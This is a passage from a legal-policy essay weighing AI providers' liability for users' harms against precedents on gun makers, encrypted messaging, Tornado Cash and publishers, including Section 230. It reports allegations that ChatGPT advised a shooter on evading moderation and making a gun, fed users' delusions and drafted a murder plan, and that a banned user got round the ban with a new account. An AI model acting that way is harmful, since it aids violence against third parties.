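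The victims suggested that makers could identify corrupt dealers from the requests they receive when the authorities trace a gun. The court replied that makers don't learn why the authorities are tracing a gun or what they find, and that private investigations could endanger undercover officers.

These reasons apply quite well to the maker of an open-weight model, who doesn't know who is running it, but most of them don't apply to the provider of a hosted model. The provider can deal with users directly, has its own record of what they wrote, and can cut off one user without affecting the rest. The court said that a duty may arise if a defendant has actual control over the wrongdoer, or a relationship that puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. But the court's worry about unlimited claims still applies to hosted models, because a chatbot's user might hurt anyone.

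The court also considered negligent entrustment, which makes a supplier liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In an early English case, *Dixon v Bell* (1816), a man sent a young girl to fetch a loaded gun and was held liable when it injured a child. The New York court thought the doctrine might cover a gun maker that kept selling to distributors it knew were supplying traffickers, but the victims had offered no evidence that any maker had done this.

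A provider that keeps serving a user who has described a planned attack resembles the careless supplier in these cases. Courts would have to decide whether to extend a doctrine about guns and cars to a chatbot, which mostly supplies words. The extension seems most reasonable when the provider knew about a particular user, because carelessness in these cases depends more on that knowledge than on the object supplied.

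### What Congress gave the gun industry

A statute gives American gun makers much of their legal protection. In the late 1990s Chicago, New Orleans and other cities sued the industry over the costs of gun crime, and some courts let such suits proceed. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), supporters said a single successful lawsuit could destroy the industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of some 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved the industry. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that the bill gave gun companies "an immunity no other industry in America has today".

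The text, in the United States Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars most civil suits against makers and sellers over the criminal misuse of guns and ammunition. It has six exceptions:

- suits against someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in certain crimes, by a person whom the crime directly harmed;
- suits against sellers for negligent entrustment, or for negligence that consists of breaking a safety law;
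- suits over a knowing violation of a law that applies to selling or marketing guns, if the violation helped cause the harm;
- suits for breach of contract or warranty;
- suits over defects in design or manufacture;
- actions by the U.S. Attorney General to enforce federal gun laws.

Under a further limit on the exception for defects, if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, that act counts as the "sole proximate cause" of the injury. Congress made something like Hart and Honoré's principle a fixed rule for these cases, which rules out the reply that the crime was exactly what the maker should have guarded against.

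An AI company can't get this immunity by comparing itself to a gun maker. The Act covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, and a court can't extend it to chatbots just because they seem similar. Some of Congress's reasons are also specific to guns, such as the constitutional right to bear arms and the federal laws that already regulate gun sales. An AI company can rely on the reasoning of decisions like *Hamilton*, which judges reached without the Act, but it has to show that the reasoning fits its own case.

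The Act doesn't protect gun companies completely. In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), families of victims of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting sued the companies that made and sold the rifle. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the argument that selling a lawful rifle to civilians made the companies responsible for crimes committed with it. It also rejected the claim of negligent entrustment, because the shop had sold the rifle to the killer's mother and had no reason to think she was dangerous. But the court let the families try to prove that the companies had advertised the rifle for illegal, military-style attacks, in breach of the state's unfair trade practices law.

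The court split four to three. The firearms trade association NSSF (2019) called the decision an overly broad reading of the exception for laws on sales and marketing. The principal defendant, Remington, settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether its advertising had contributed to the shooting. The distinction between selling a dangerous product and encouraging its criminal use is familiar from *Grokster*, and it should apply to AI companies too.

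In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act ruled out an ordinary negligence claim, so Mexico argued that the companies had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. Kagan accepted that some dealers did this and that the companies knew. But Mexico hadn't identified those dealers or any particular illegal sale, and the companies sold to independent distributors rather than directly to dealers. An "ordinary merchant" isn't an accomplice merely because it knows that some customers will misuse its goods.

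Kagan contrasted this with a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed at most 100 grains a year, but the pharmacy sold this one 30,000 to 36,000, at least 300 times as much. It also offered him discounts on his largest orders, although the authorities had warned it that doctors who broke the law were buying from it.

Unlike the immunity, Kagan's account of aiding and abetting comes from general legal principles, so it can help AI companies. A provider is probably not an accomplice if it treats all its users alike and merely fails to prevent misuse. It has done more than fail to act if its chatbot gives specific help with a user's plan, though it may not have wanted the plan to succeed. Unlike Mexico, victims of chatbot users can also sue for negligence, because no federal statute like the gun Act bars such suits against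 AI companies.

A U.S. Senate discussion draft, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would broaden gun companies' immunity and require courts to dismiss pending suits that it covers.

### Chatbot users who hurt other people

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). Some concern harm to the users themselves. Thirty were new suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in February 2026.

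OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, months before the shooting, after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. She got around the ban by opening a second account (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued, making a similar allegation against the company's leadership (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

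The victims accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia and that it had no legal duty to report her. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's motion to dismiss, the company says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The victims say that an update in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

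Both sides can use the refusals as evidence. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, so OpenAI can say it took care. But they also suggest that its systems repeatedly detected something wrong with her requests. An automatic refusal doesn't mean that any employee knew about the request, but the discussion in 2025 shows that some employees knew about her earlier messages. The refusals also don't show what ChatGPT said when it didn't refuse. The same report cites *Mother Jones*, which found that ChatGPT had advised her on evading OpenAI's moderation and on making a gun.

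OpenAI also rejects a comparison with psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. It based this duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and thought that saving lives justified the risk of some unnecessary warnings.

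Unlike therapists, a chatbot provider's staff don't meet or examine users, and the provider serves so many people that even a small rate of false alarms could send the police to the homes of many novelists, gamers and people with unwelcome thoughts. Some users who need help might stop asking for it. These are good reasons not to require providers to report every violent message, but they are much weaker when employees have read a particular person's messages and found them alarming enough to ban her. Calling the police about her would have done little harm, although they might not have been able to prevent the attack.

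Whether OpenAI should have told the police is also a separate issue from whether ChatGPT helped her. The gun slogan offers little defense to a charge of failing to warn, since nobody expects a gun to report its owner. Even if a court finds that OpenAI had no legal duty to warn, its silence may still have been morally wrong. In early December, Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the release of the conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), which should show how specific her threats were and what help ChatGPT gave her. The court has not yet ruled whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

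Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University make similar claims. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In a related suit, OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If that is true, its position is stronger than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff had reviewed the user's messages. A widow also argues that constitutional free speech protection doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

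In other suits, the chatbot allegedly influenced the user's reasons for violence as well as the means. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a claim that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams of Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her. If these allegations are true, the users' acts were less informed than a planned murder usually is, so OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that those acts broke the chain of causation.

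The gun comparison leaves out a chatbot's influence on its user's plans. A gun doesn't help anyone make a plan, while a chatbot can answer questions about a particular plan and suggest changes. The gun's maker is also absent when someone fires it, but a hosted model runs on the provider's computers.

| | Gun maker | Gun dealer | Maker of an open-weight model | Provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
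| Deals with the person who does the harm | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually |
| Could learn of the plan | Rarely | At the sale, if the buyer reveals it | Rarely | Yes, if the user writes about it |
| Can stop further use | No | No | No | Yes, unless the user opens another account |
| Product can give tailored advice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Product can injure someone directly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

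The last row favors AI companies. A chatbot's user still has to get a weapon and use it, and may have been able to find the same advice in a library. Comparing a chatbot to a gun can therefore exaggerate how dangerous the chatbot is while understating how much its provider knows and can do.

### Proposals to shield AI developers

The gun industry's immunity doesn't cover AI companies, so some have sought their own from legislatures. A bill proposed in Illinois in 2026, SB 3444, would protect the developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published reports on safety and transparency. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Oddly, the bill would protect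 a qualifying developer from suits over an attack that killed 100 people, but not over a smaller one like the attack in Tumbler Ridge.

Other proposals are narrower or set more conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes using AI for their clients, if the developer publishes detailed documentation. It wouldn't cover attacks by members of the public. The private governance framework that compares AI to other basic technologies would protect developers from suits over customers' misuse if a private regulator has certified them.

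Supporters of such shields argue that open-ended liability for strangers' crimes could keep useful models off the market, particularly those of smaller companies. They add that juries in different states may demand incompatible precautions, and that a developer that follows a clear standard deserves to know it has done enough. This is a reasonable case for a shield that depends on actual precautions, but a weaker one for a shield that depends mainly on publishing reports, because a company can accurately describe poor safeguards.

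*Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil 2024) uses the example of a school shooting to give an economic argument for holding suppliers liable. If gun shops were liable, they could require customers to buy insurance, and insurers would charge dangerous customers more or turn them away. Holding only the shooter liable doesn't work, because most shooters are what economists call judgment-proof: they have far too little money to compensate their victims. A shop that is never liable also has no reason to protect its guns from theft any better than a computer store protects its laptops. The same reasoning applies to how well an AI company guards its model's weights against theft.

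This argument concerns incentives and compensation rather than blame. A company's ability to pay doesn't make it guilty, and a rule based only on ability to pay could punish a careful developer for a crime it couldn't realistically have prevented. But victims who sue the user, as the gun slogan implies they should, may get nothing. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, who was 18, is dead and is unlikely to have left enough to compensate the injured and the families of those killed.

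Erdil's point also applies to the companies themselves. A developer could not pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one, even without a liability shield. For harms on that scale, legislators would need to require precautions or insurance in advance.

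## Encryption: makers who cannot see the use

Gun makers rarely find out who will misuse their guns. Companies that sell end-to-end encrypted messaging deliberately design their products so that they can't read what customers write. These services scramble each message, and only the sender and the recipient have the keys to unscramble it. Kidnappers and drug dealers use such services too, but few people blame the makers for what these customers arrange.

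People who defend AI companies borrow three arguments from the makers of encryption: that a maker isn't to blame for misuse it can't see, that a weakness built in to catch criminals endangers everyone else, and that software is speech, which governments shouldn't suppress.

### Apple and the locked phone

Ignorance usually excuses a supplier that isn't at fault for being ignorant. The maker of an encrypted messenger chose a design that prevents it from reading messages, but it had a good reason. Customers want to keep their messages from thieves, employers and violent husbands, and a company that can read messages can also leak them. One test of such a reason is whether the maker would have chosen the same design if none of its customers were criminals, and the maker of an ordinary encrypted messenger would have.

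The best-known dispute about such a design followed a shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, in which a married couple killed 14 people before the police killed them. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode. Apple didn't have the passcode either, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, and an iPhone takes about 0.08 seconds to check each one, so trying them all would take

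10,000 × 0.08 = 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

Apple had already handed over data from its own servers, but it refused to write the software. The government relied partly on a 1977 Supreme Court decision that made a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialed. That company already used the equipment in its own business, whereas Apple would have had to create a new means of access. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn accepted a similar objection from Apple in a drug case. The San Bernardino dispute ended in March without a ruling, when the FBI got into the phone with someone else's help.

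The dispute was about whether Apple had to help investigate the shooting, and nobody claimed that Apple was to blame for it. The comparison therefore helps an AI company that tells the police it has no record of a user's prompts, but not one whose model gave the user advice on the attack.

### Why a refusal is not a backdoor

Apple called the software a backdoor, meaning a way around a product's protection. Harold Abelson and 14 other security experts had argued in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that access built for the police also creates openings for criminals and foreign spies. Intruders exploited such access around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics, when they took over the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment and listened to the calls of the prime minister and about 100 other people.

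Someone could similarly object that a model's safeguards are a defect the company imposes on everyone because of a few criminals. But if an intruder finds a backdoor, customers are worse off than if nobody had built it, whereas a user who gets around a model's refusals gets only what a model without safeguards would have provided at once.

An AI provider can also refuse a request without intruding on a private conversation. A messaging company would have to break into a conversation between two people to find out what they are writing. When someone asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the request goes to the provider's own system, which can decline without any employee reading it. The refusal protects the privacy of the woman, who is a third party to the exchange.

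The backdoor argument applies better to the records that providers keep to catch misuse. Millions of private conversations would attract thieves, and courts can order a company to produce them. Scanning on people's own devices raises a similar worry. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on iPhones, before upload, against a list of known child abuse images. Critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple later dropped the plan. A model that runs on someone's laptop would deserve the same criticism if it reported suspicious requests to its maker, but not if it merely refused them.

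### Whether weights are speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. When he asked the U.S. State Department whether he could publish it, the department classified it as a munition and told him he needed an export license. He sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

The case concerned source code, the text that programmers write, which a computer can't run until another program translates it into object code. The majority reasoned that source code is expression because people write it for other people to read, and cryptographers use it to explain ideas much as economists use graphs. When the government objected that source code also makes machines do things, the majority replied that having a function doesn't remove its protection as expression. It pointed out that computers would soon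 respond to spoken commands, which would still be speech. The majority expressed no opinion on object code.

The opinion is no longer in force. Hug (1999) withdrew it in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

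That month another appeals court reached a similar conclusion. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The trial judge had ruled against him because people export encryption software "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas" (quoted by the legal site Internet Library). In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But he called the issue difficult because source code is both expressive and functional, and he thought judges should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 a third appeals court treated even object code as speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

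A model's weights are more like object code than source code. Snuffle fits on fewer than four printed pages, but a model with 70 billion weights would fill 70 million at 1,000 numbers to a page, and nobody could learn much by reading them. The reasoning in *Bernstein* therefore doesn't extend easily to weights. The trial judge's reason in *Junger*, which the appeals court rejected for source code, applies to weights fairly well, since most people who download a model want to run it.

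The best reply is that scientists do learn from weights, though they need instruments. Arditi and colleagues couldn't have found the pattern behind refusals in 13 models without the weights their makers had published. A court could reasonably protect publication for such research and still allow restrictions aimed at what a model can do.

Even full protection as speech wouldn't show that the maker is blameless. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to officials having almost unlimited discretion to decide in advance what a scientist could publish. A newspaper doesn't need a license to print, but it can still be liable for libel.

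### Choosing not to know

Not knowing is a poor excuse for a supplier that avoided finding out so it could claim ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design, and he found no problem.

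The U.S. Supreme Court held that inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, but that willful blindness counts as knowledge. A willfully blind defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. Recklessness and carelessness aren't enough. The Court found that the fryer company met this test, since it could hardly have had another reason for withholding information from its lawyer.

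If the provider of an image service suspects that many customers are making fake nudes and cancels an internal study so that nobody can confirm it, that looks like willful blindness. A provider that deletes prompts after a day because its customers are doctors and lawyers also limits what it can learn, but for a reason that would hold even if every customer were honest. A company that never thought to check falls outside the legal test, though it may still be morally to blame if it should have checked. Willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, so proving willful blindness may not be enough where the law requires intent, as it does under *Cox* for contributory copyright infringement.

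Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, completely failed the test of honest customers. It sold modified BlackBerry phones without working cameras, microphones or GPS, sent their encrypted messages through servers abroad, and remotely erased phones that police had seized. Its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that the company had made the phones for trafficking too. He pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. He knew what his customers were doing without reading their messages, and he had tailored the service to them. The conviction therefore doesn't threaten the makers of ordinary encrypted messengers, but it should worry anyone who advertises a private, unlogged image generator to people who want to make fake nude images of their classmates.

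### Tornado Cash

The developers of Tornado Cash are a harder case because they offered the same privacy to everyone. Tornado Cash hides who is paying whom in Ether, a cryptocurrency whose transactions appear on a public ledger. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 Ether, in a shared pool, receives a secret code, and later withdraws the same sum to a different account. If five people have each made one deposit, an observer with no other clues has a one-in-five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right one. With thousands of users, the chance is tiny. One man used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared Russian hackers would target him, and North Korea's Lazarus Group used it to launder stolen money.

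In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up the power to change or stop its pools. American and Dutch judges have treated that decision very differently. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, but Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, held that the Treasury had no authority to sanction the pools because the statute allowed it to block foreign "property", and nobody owned or controlled this code. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* suggests that the reasoning wouldn't help projects whose organizers keep some control. The ruling interprets one word in a statute, so it doesn't show that the people who wrote the code were innocent.

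A Dutch court had convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering six months earlier. He argued that users were responsible for any abuse and that he had no technical way to prevent it. The judges answered that he should have built one in, according to the District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*. They found that the program had laundered at least $1.2 billion from 36 thefts. Pertsev had taken part in online chats about the thefts and had kept improving the program's anonymity. The court said he "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the money came from crime, according to a translated passage in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. This is a lower standard than willful blindness in *Global-Tech*, since it doesn't require deliberate steps to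 avoid the truth. Lawyers quoted in Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak* complain that the judgment doesn't settle how specific a developer's knowledge must be, or when he must have it.

The Dutch answer traces blame back to an earlier choice, as we do with a drunk driver. It is persuasive against someone who keeps adding concealment after learning about the thefts. As a general rule it is too broad, because it would also blame the maker of an encrypted messenger for not building in a way to intervene. Pertsev's responsibility should depend on whether he could have obstructed thieves without exposing everyone else. In 2023 a group that included Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, described a pool whose users could prove that their money didn't come from listed thefts without revealing which deposit was theirs. The description came after Pertsev's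 arrest, but it suggests that privacy and precautions were more compatible than he claimed.

Another developer, Roman Storm, stood trial in the United States. His lawyers compared Tornado Cash to a VPN (a service that hides a person's internet address), an encrypted messaging app and a hammer, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). They also said the developers had tried to block some users. Prosecutors replied that Storm knew about more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, kept the business running after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for one of the thefts, and made more than $12 million with his co-founders, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. In August 2025 the jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting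 business but deadlocked on money laundering and sanctions charges.

Neither criminal case is over. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in August that a retrial on the two deadlocked charges would start on 26 April 2027, and that the judge hadn't yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox* in his defense. The comparison isn't very close, because the Supreme Court relied on the fact that the Copyright Act doesn't mention helpers, while federal criminal law expressly punishes people who conspire in a crime or assist it. Pertsev's appeal has no hearing date, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, and the moderator of a panel on the case hoped for one in 2027.

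### What a host can see

The provider of a hosted model can seldom claim, as an encrypted messaging service can, that it is unable to see what its users are doing. Its computers usually have to process the prompt in readable form, and it often keeps a copy. Some companies process requests in sealed systems that their own staff can't look into, which improves privacy. But a filter can run inside the sealed system too, so the company can still refuse to make fake nudes, even though it can't investigate the people who ask for them.

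A provider may be able to read prompts without having read them, and no company could have people read them all. A provider can reasonably let software pick out the most alarming conversations for staff to check. Reading prompts also gives no warning of harms that the user didn't ask for, such as a false claim that someone was convicted of fraud.

The law professor Eugene Volokh warns that making suppliers responsible for their customers' conduct gives suppliers power over those customers. In *The Reverse Spiderman Principle*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he describes how American officials in the early 1900s wanted telegraph and telephone companies to cut off suspected bookmakers. A Kentucky court refused to require it, saying that "common carriers are not the censors of public or private morals". In 2007 California's supreme court rejected a claim that a landlord should have refused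 to rent to gang members, fearing that landlords would turn away families because of their ethnicity, their teenage children or the way they dressed. Volokh adds that policing tends to grow because the people a company hires to look for misuse have jobs that depend on finding it.

These are good reasons to be careful about what we demand of AI companies, but they apply less to refusing a request than to excluding a person. The landlord has to guess what sort of people his tenants are, and if he guesses wrong, a family loses its home. A model can refuse one picture and still help the same user with a tax return. It doesn't need to guess the user's character, because the user has said what the picture should show. Similarly, gas station staff can refuse a visibly drunk customer without spying on anyone, and Volokh himself notes a rare 2021 New Mexico decision that held a gas station liable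 for selling gas to a drunk driver.

AI companies also already have the power that worries Volokh, and they use it for their own reasons. If they were freed from responsibility, they would keep that power and decide for themselves whether protecting the woman in the fake nude justifies a filter.

His argument is much stronger against duties to ban users or report them to the police. Such duties could also expand without any change in the law. As nationwide criminal record checks became cheap, American employers who skipped them ran a greater risk of losing negligence suits, so many now check everyone. AI has made searching conversations cheap too, and courts might decide that a careful provider would search them all. One way to limit this is to hold providers responsible mainly for what their models produce, and to require reports only when staff have found a specific and serious threat.

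### Releasing the weights

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has something close to the privacy of an encrypted message. A patient can ask about a disease, or a lawyer can summarize a client's papers, without any company seeing the question or the papers. Nobody can close the user's account or quietly change the model. Volokh's concern is therefore a particularly good argument for open-weight models.

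The maker can't see the prompts, and has an honest reason for that. But it chose to release the model, and it can predict misuse without knowing who will be responsible. Suppose 2 million people download a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for some grave harm. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000 ≈ 1 − 0.135 ≈ 86%.

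These figures are invented, and they don't by themselves show that the release is wrong, since a similar calculation would show that misuse of a popular kitchen knife is almost certain. The maker also has to ask how much harm the release would add. It may add very little if an equally capable model is already free to download, but it adds much more if the new model can do something dangerous that no available model can.

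The maker of an open-weight model can test what users could do with it before publishing. Because users can train refusals away, testing only the version that refuses reveals little about what they could do soon after release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They found that it still did worse than o3, a model the company offered only as a service, and that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. If someone later finds a use the maker missed, the maker has a good excuse if it ran an honest test like this, but not if it skipped the test so that it could plead ignorance.

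Checking whether an image model can produce sexual pictures of children may itself be a crime, and in November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorized testers do it. A maker can reduce the risk without generating such pictures by removing sexual images from the training data, as Stability AI largely did for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. A determined user can train the ability back in, but needs suitable pictures, some skill and computing time, and becomes much more clearly responsible for the result.

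The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It exempts the makers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Makers of models that pose such a risk have to test them and reduce the risk, even though they can't see how people use the models after release.

Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether a person who can't change a piece of code should be responsible forever for what others do with it, according to the DeFi Education Fund. It seems fair to hold the maker of an open-weight model responsible for the decision to publish, judged by what it knew or should have found out at the time. A use that nobody could have foreseen doesn't make that decision worse. But each release is a new decision. If strangers turned a company's first image model into nudify apps, the company can't say it had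 no idea this would happen when it publishes a second model trained on the same kind of pictures.

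## Publishers: answering for words

English and American judges have worked out several grades of responsibility for other people's words. These fall between the position of a newspaper, which reads everything it prints and can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter just as the reader can, and that of a company that runs an encrypted messenger and reads none of the messages it carries. All of these grades are based on the assumption that a person wrote the words, which isn't true when a chatbot generates a false claim that someone was convicted of fraud.

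### From the newspaper to the telephone company

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and libel is the written kind. The statement has to reach at least one person other than the victim, which lawyers call publication. People who repeat a libel are generally as liable as the person who first made it. A newspaper is responsible for a reader's letter because its editor chose the letter, could have checked it, and gave it a far bigger audience than its writer had.

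Printing firms used to face the same liability. American courts now generally hold that a firm printing a customer's text is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the text is libelous, because the firm reproduces finished pages and has no say in their content. The same rule covers distributors, such as bookshops, newsstands and libraries.

The best-known reason for treating distributors leniently comes from *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, and a court convicted the bookseller Eleazar Smith without proof that he knew what was in the book. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that if booksellers were liable for everything they stocked, they would stock only what they had read, and customers would lose access to many lawful books as well as obscene ones. The Court didn't say how much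 a bookseller has to know before the state can punish him.

Telephone companies have even less responsibility. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), a customer had used rented equipment to play callers recorded messages that defamed the plaintiff. New York's highest court held that the company wasn't liable, even though it knew about the messages. One judge used a tool analogy, reasoning that IBM wouldn't be responsible for a libel typed on a leased typewriter, or Xerox for one copied on a leased photocopier, even after a warning.

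| Role | Liable for someone else's libel | Main reason | Closest use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | As if it had made the statement itself | It chooses and can check what it prints | A chatbot account that posts its answers publicly |
| Contract printer | If it knows or has reason to know | It reproduces a customer's finished text | A model that corrects the spelling of a user's essay |
| Bookshop or library | If it knows or has reason to know | It can't read everything it stocks | A search tool that quotes a web page word for word |
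| Telephone company | Generally not, even after a complaint | It only carries messages | A firm that rents out computers on which a customer runs an open-weight model |

A private chat in which the model invents a criminal conviction doesn't fit the lower three rows, because nobody else wrote the accusation. The provider is more like a newspaper whose own reporter made up a story, except that a reporter would know the story was false. The maker of an open-weight model is closer to IBM, because it doesn't deliver the accusation to any reader and can't correct copies that strangers are running, even after a complaint.

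### Section 230

In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a library and held that it wasn't liable for a libel it hadn't known about. Four years later a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened its users' posts. So a service could apparently reduce its legal risk by not screening posts.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The section doesn't affect copyright law, so Midjourney can't use it as a defense against Disney's copyright claims.

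In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protects distributors as well as publishers. Shortly after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and, at one point, an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL, once warned, was like a bookshop that knows it is selling a libel. The court rejected this argument. In a passage quoted by the Daily Journal, it said that Congress had decided to shield services acting as "intermediaries for other parties' potentially injurious messages". It feared that a service facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone objected to.

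Section 230's protection ends where a service helps to create the unlawful content. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, explains the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people looking for housing and required them to answer allegedly discriminatory questions. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't protect the site's use of those questions, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged illegality. Section 230 did protect the site for what users wrote in an open "Additional Comments" box.

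The court also said that a website would keep its protection if it corrected a user's spelling, but would lose it if it deleted the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork", because the deletion would create the libel. Losing the protection doesn't make a website liable. Roommates.com still won its case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing statute didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

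### Whose information is an output?

A company could argue that its chatbot's answers come from other people, because the user supplies the prompt and the model learned from other people's writing. Courts have often protected algorithms that sort or match what users post without changing it, and Fortune (2025) describes how an AI company might extend that reasoning to outputs based solely on "neutral processing" of user inputs. The policy behind *Zeran* might also support the argument, since no company could check every answer before a user reads it.

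The main opposing argument is that the statute's test is who created the information, even in part. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, points out that human authors also get nearly all their words from things they have read. If a blogger assembled an accusation by copying each word from a different web page, the accusation would still be the blogger's. Reason, a libertarian magazine that strongly supports Section 230, also treats the chatbot as the content provider.

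Volokh's argument seems right for an invented conviction that isn't in the prompt or any document. It is less convincing when a search tool accurately quotes a false newspaper report, because someone else created that report. A single answer may contain both kinds of sentence. Villanueva notes that the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 claim by claim in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, a case about inaccurate public records, and denied protection where the company's own processing had allegedly caused the errors.

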